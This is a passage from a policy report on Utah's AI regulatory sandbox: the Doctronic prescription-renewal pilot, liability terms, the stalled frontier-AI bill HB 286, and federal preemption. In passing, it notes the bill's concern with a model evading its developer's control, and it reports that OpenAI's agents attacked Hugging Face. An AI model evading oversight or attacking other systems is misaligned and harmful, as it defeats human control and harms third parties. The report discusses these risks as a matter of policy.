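The American College of Physicians made this distinction in its own letter, acknowledging that physicians were reviewing renewals for now but objecting to any plan for an AI system to approve them without a physician's review at the time. It said a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. On May 13, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the Board's call for suspension and wanted a review of the pilot's legality and accountability as well as its safety. The Office's general reply to such concerns is that pilots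 move to lighter supervision "on evidence, not on schedule".

Some medical critics are open to AI prescribing under certain conditions. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. But he would accept AI prescribing if it had to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, and he has called for a licensing framework for clinical AI. Emory researchers also saw possible benefits in carefully defined settings, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*.

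### What the AI cannot see

A pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient has received, but not whether their kidneys are failing or a doctor told them last week to stop taking one. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine in August 2026 noted that nothing in the public materials showed that Doctronic's system could see laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as Nonalgorithmic quotes them.

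The Office had already considered this problem in its policy memorandum of May 6, 2026, which set out three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's health record from another provider, or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic would recommend one of those steps on the patient's first or second visit, but patients could decline both and give a reason.
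- **Option C:** The pilot would continue unchanged.

The Office chose Option B. It argued that Option A would restrict access and hold Doctronic to a higher standard than some existing services. For example, Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval, and telehealth companies often renew prescriptions without a patient's earlier records. The Office also wanted to learn why patients decline to share their records.

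The comparison with other services is fair but incomplete, as the Office recognised. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The Office also acknowledged that past records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients need.

The argument about access is weaker. The Office cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, but Option A would not have excluded them, because they could have taken the free appointment. It would have excluded only people who had no retrievable record and refused to speak to a clinician.

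The Office also argued that full records would add little safety because the formulary already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposed laboratory checks for several drugs still on the list. Patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, would need current laboratory results on file, screening questions before each refill, and a physician visit around day 90. Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The memorandum also proposed banning automatic renewal of short steroid courses and removing the heart rhythm drug flecainide and others in its class from the formulary.

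The Office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache medicines. Its public list of contract changes does not include the new screening questions, the blood tests or Option B.

### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Responsibility for a mistaken prescription renewal is harder to assign with Doctronic than with a doctor. According to an article in JAMA Internal Medicine, it is spread across the developer, a contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. In a JAMA Health Forum commentary, Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello wrote that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts had not resolved such questions, mostly because nobody had asked them to.

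The Office replies that patients can still sue, that every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, and that each company must have malpractice insurance that covers its AI or set aside its own money for claims. It also says in its FAQ that companies cannot broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms.

In the May memorandum, the Office objected to a clause in Doctronic's terms saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and to another denying that its services created a doctor-patient relationship. It wanted both removed for renewals. It also wanted to stop Doctronic from capping damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The JAMA Internal Medicine article, published nearly four months later, still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. Such terms could make it hard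 for a patient to pursue even a good claim under Utah law.

### The federal question

Doctronic must still follow federal law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. When reporters asked whether Doctronic had sought the FDA's permission, its executives would not say, and Oskowitz said the company tried not to get "too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side".

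The Office says that its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority and that it coordinates with federal partners. That is correct, but it leaves open whether Doctronic's software needs FDA clearance. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). This lets the pilot continue, but the FDA has not determined that the software is safe and could still decide to intervene.

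### From renewals to new prescriptions

Since the dispute, the Office has given doctors a larger role in its reviews. The Medical Licensing Board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on proposals. An advisory network of local and national clinical leaders also reviews proposals, and third-party evaluators approved by the Office will review new ones. In October 2026 the Office signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

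The pilots have become more ambitious. Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which approval of one limited use leads quickly to much wider ones. Nine months after the Doctronic announcement, the Office authorised Nolla Health's AI to diagnose acne and prescribe new medicines for it. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the three October pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

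Nolla's AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and it must refuse or escalate any patient who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. Weekly reviews after the fact can replace this approval only if, over hundreds of cases, the AI has an agreement rate of at least 95% and misses no case that its rules should have stopped.

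The Office says it requires more evidence when the risk is higher. But the 95% threshold is lower than the 98% that Legion must exceed for renewals. The mild medicines and the second physician may justify the difference, but the Office has not explained it.

On November 24, 2026, the Office and Representative Dave Shallenberger published draft legislation that would address some of the doctors' objections. According to Nonalgorithmic, AI that acts before a clinician reviews its decision could operate only under an agreement with the Office. Anyone who controls such a system, including its developer, would be liable for malpractice as a health care provider, and no agreement could waive that liability. A patient could recover full damages from any one of the parties that control the system.

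The draft also defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider assessing each output for the individual patient before the patient receives it, with the power to change or reject it. Checking a sample or checking afterwards does not count. By that definition, Doctronic's patients would lose meaningful review as soon as their medicine group entered phase two. The draft would still allow this under an agreement, but the Office could keep signing such agreements only if legislators also extended the Act.

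## Is Utah a model for other states, and can its approach survive federal preemption?

Another state could copy Utah's standing office for studying AI, its practice of negotiating regulatory relief with individual companies, or its narrow laws on subjects the office has studied. ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*, from a Georgetown University project that catalogues AI laws, calls Utah's approach a "lighter-touch, institution-first model". Utah built an organisation before it imposed many duties on companies, and it has limited those duties to particular uses, such as mental health chatbots.

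The easiest part for other states to copy is probably the Office's routine for working with legislators, which Boyd described in Deseret News' *Utahns speak their minds on AI policy* (2026). For each policy recommendation, the Office forms a small working group that meets before, during and after the staff's work. The Legislature also has an AI working group that talks with the Office regularly. Another state could do all this without waiving any rules, much as Utah developed the main ideas of its mental health law before it signed an agreement with ElizaChat.

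Under Governor Cox's Pro-Human AI Initiative, staff at the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now ask two questions in their work with companies, according to the Office: whether a tool expands what a person can do, and whether that person can understand and challenge what it did. These questions are useful for a prescription chatbot, but they are not a legal test. Cox also signed an executive order on AI in state government in October 2026. KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* describes new tasks for the agencies that run the state's technology and staff training, but none specifically for the Office.

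### How other sandboxes compare

Texas has the state scheme most similar to Utah's, created by its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act. It would let AI developers obtain waivers of federal regulations for up to ten years, according to a note by the law firm Hooper Lundy, *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026).

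| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants relief | The Office and the body responsible for the rule | The Department of Information Resources, with the agency responsible for the rule | The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, after review by the agency responsible for the rule |
| How long | 12 months at first; any extension needs the Office's approval | Up to 36 months, or longer for good cause | Two years at first, ten at most |
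| What stays in force | Federal law and every state rule the agreement does not name | Federal law and the Act's own bans, such as the one on AI intended to encourage self-harm | State law, including professional licensing |

Utah has the strictest time limit of the three, because a company has to justify itself again after a year. The federal maximum is ten years, which is long enough for a test to become an ordinary business. Texas is clearer about what a company can never do, because its legislature listed bans that no agency can waive. Utah leaves most of those limits to each contract.

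Delaware is harder to compare because its 2025 resolution directed the state's AI Commission to design a sandbox for AI agents without setting its terms.

These similarities do not show that anyone copied Utah. The clearest case of borrowing is within the state, where the 2024 AI law adapted Utah's general sandbox of 2021. Arizona opened a sandbox for financial products before either, in 2018. GovTech's *Utah Looks to AI to Make Prescription Renewals More Efficient* also mentions AI sandboxes in Arizona, Massachusetts and New Jersey. Arizona's lets state agencies experiment with AI, and New Jersey's is for state workers, about 20% of whom were using it in the fall of 2025, so neither has much in common with a waiver of medical licensing rules.

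Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told GovTech that he hoped other states would follow Utah. Neither GovTech nor ETO names a state that has copied Utah's law.

### The case for and against sandboxes

The main argument for a sandbox is that it lets legislators see how a product behaves before they write permanent rules for it. A sandbox can also lower a small company's cost of entering a regulated market, because the company no longer has to guess what the regulator will do.

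Some evidence for the second benefit comes from finance, where sandboxes are older. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues studied Britain's financial sandbox in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements. Companies that entered the sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards than companies that did not. That is an advantage for a startup, but it doesn't show whether customers were better off.

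An agreement with the Office also gives a company an advantage over competitors. Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, warned in *The Sandbox Paradox* (2020) that sandboxes can give the chosen companies a privilege their rivals lack. In Utah, a company with an agreement can use AI to renew prescriptions, while a rival without one risks a penalty for doing the same. The Office reduces this problem by publishing its contracts, so a rival can at least see what terms to ask for.

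Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a related risk. The Office has nothing to test without willing companies, and it meets with them every month, so it could come to see a pilot's success as its own. Outside reviewers and published data help guard against this, but the Office still chooses the reviewers and decides when to relax supervision.

The evidence from these pilots is also limited. Companies choose to apply, the Office picks among them, and the first few hundred users may differ from later users. Doctronic's results can inform a decision about Doctronic, but they are a weaker basis for a law covering every company that wants to renew prescriptions.

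A sandbox attracts only companies that need a waiver. No Utah licensing rule stops OpenAI or Anthropic from training a more powerful model, so they have no reason to ask the Office for a waiver to do so. To influence how those companies handle severe risks, Utah would have to impose a duty on them. A legislator tried this in 2026, and the White House objected.

### Congress and the White House try to limit state laws

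The dispute over federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, dates from 2025. That May, the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a tax and spending bill. The moratorium exempted laws that mainly removed legal obstacles to AI, so Utah's sandbox would probably have survived, but its restrictions on mental health chatbots probably would not. In July the Senate, including both of Utah's senators, voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

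Congressional leaders failed in a second attempt later that year, and President Trump then turned to an executive order (opinion piece, Deseret News, 2026). According to Cabrera's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026), Cox had argued before the order that states should protect children from AI's harms.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, a point that Alan Butler, who leads the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made repeatedly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force has to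 persuade a court to block a law, and a funding cut only pressures legislators.

### HB 286

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. He told KUER (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026) that he was thinking of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after talking with ChatGPT about his mental health. Raine's family is suing OpenAI.

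The Utah Legislature's bill *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, to publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments. The plans would have had to address catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model would materially contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

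The bill also required child protection plans for chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. It set civil penalties for violations and protected employees who reported safety concerns.

HB 286 would have changed the Office's job considerably by requiring frontier developers to report safety incidents to it. Until then, companies had reported to the Office only if they chose to sign agreements with it. The Office would also have assessed the risks and recommended laws each year, but the bill provided no money for this work.

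On January 27 a House committee backed a revised version of HB 286 by 8 votes to 0, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). The White House replied with a one-sentence memo dated February 12, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the legislation "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the memo went to Cullimore, the Office's main sponsor in the Senate.

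The memo did not explain what was wrong with the bill. Senator Michael McKell, its Senate sponsor, told KUER that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them either. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand some of the administration's concerns about states legislating on national security, and that the House would keep studying the proposal. Before the memo, Fiefia had told a House committee that the bill called for companies to explain how they would keep people safe and to report incidents, but did not dictate how they built their models.

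More than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump on March 3 to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to the law firm Mintz's briefing *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed to the executive order's exception for child safety. That exception only limits which state laws the administration should ask Congress to preempt, so it does not stop the White House from lobbying against a bill. Much of HB 286 was also not about children. But the legislators had reason to feel misled, because the administration had presented the exception as a reassurance.

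The House never voted on HB 286, and on March 6 the bill went into the file for bills that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service. Fiefia blamed the White House in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The memo probably mattered, given Schultz's comments, but it may not have been the only cause. KUER reported that the bill had been stalled since the beginning of February, more than a week before the date on the memo.

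Narrower bills did better. By late February the House had passed Fiefia's companion chatbot bill, which would require hourly reminders to minors that they are not talking to a human. The House had also unanimously passed a bill on intimate deepfakes that its sponsor, Representative Ariel Defay, said she had developed with the Office and industry. According to Cabrera, Republican leaders were more comfortable regulating how companies use AI than how they develop it.

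### Extreme risks return to the agenda

On September 14, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Cox raised the same ideas in an open letter asking Congress for a national framework on frontier AI. He wanted mandatory reporting of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, independent evaluations of the most advanced models, and a ban on selling key components to China, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. He said he was not asking for a moratorium. The same day, Trump said that the country already had enough power over AI companies.

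The letter fits a distinction Cox drew in February, even though he said then that regulation "should be left to the states". He treated the development of models, which has implications for competition with China, differently from the sale of sexualised chatbots to children in Utah. The letter contains a request for Congress to deal with frontier development, but none for it to take over the protection of children.

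The next day, Boyd told the Business and Labor Interim Committee that AI far more capable than humans could be dangerous, but that AI's advances had not yet created "a real extinction level risk". The Office was therefore not recommending an "extinction threat plan" for the state. He said it was watching the issue and that nobody really knew what to do that far ahead.

Boyd was more definite about transparency. The recent attacks had involved models that the public could not use, and outsiders did not know whether the companies had disclosed every problem. Boyd gave legislators the options of incident reporting, capability disclosure and whistleblower protection, much of which had been in HB 286.

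Representative Ken Ivory, a Republican from West Jordan, was surprised that Boyd was not more worried. He asked what the state should be doing and invited Boyd to calm the fears he had picked up from a podcast. Senator Dan McCay, a Republican from Riverton, instead doubted that government would make things better and feared that too much oversight would help Chinese developers catch up. According to KSL, he said companies already face legal consequences if their technology causes harm.

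McCay is right that existing law can punish a company after an accident. But a lawsuit depends on someone knowing what happened, and the details of the Hugging Face attack emerged only gradually. Incident reporting would help even if legislators shared McCay's doubts about stricter rules. Boyd's answer to Ivory is less satisfying, because watching the issue is of limited use if companies do not have to tell the Office what their unreleased models can do.

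### What a federal law would displace

The main preemption bill in Congress at the end of 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would stop states from imposing new substantive requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, rules for companies that deploy AI, and protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast.

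Most of Utah's current AI laws would probably survive this preemption. The rule that AI is no defence supports general consumer law, and the disclosure duties fall on businesses that use AI with customers. The mental health chatbot law mostly regulates how suppliers deal with users, but it is somewhat more exposed because one company can be both the developer and the supplier, and courts might read "developer" broadly.

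A new version of HB 286 would be much more vulnerable to preemption. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring the bill's safety plans and incident reports, although its child protection plans might survive. Fiefia, who won a state Senate seat in November, could still reintroduce the bill in January.

The federal bill may also change. In November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal law did. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the chances of that version. Someone would then have to decide which law is more protective when, for example, one requires faster reports and the other more detailed ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported in early December that a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate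 still disagreed about preemption.

The administration has other ways to pressure states. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law may already preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act. Colorado also faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, and replaced its law with a milder one before any court ruled. Utah's disclosure rules are a less obvious target because they require a company to identify its AI, not to change how the model makes decisions.

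The sandbox agreements are even safer from preemption because they relax Utah's own rules, which opponents of state regulation have little reason to oppose. The FRONTIER Act's limits on auditing and incident reporting could raise questions about the Office's supervision of participants, but companies accept that supervision voluntarily in exchange for regulatory relief.

Preemption could still weaken the Office indirectly. If Congress displaced the state rule that a company wants waived, the company would have no reason to sign an agreement, and the Office would lose its leverage to demand monthly data or a physician's review. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the SANDBOX Act would displace state medical licensing rules. The Utah law's repeal date in July 2027 is the more immediate threat to the current pilots.
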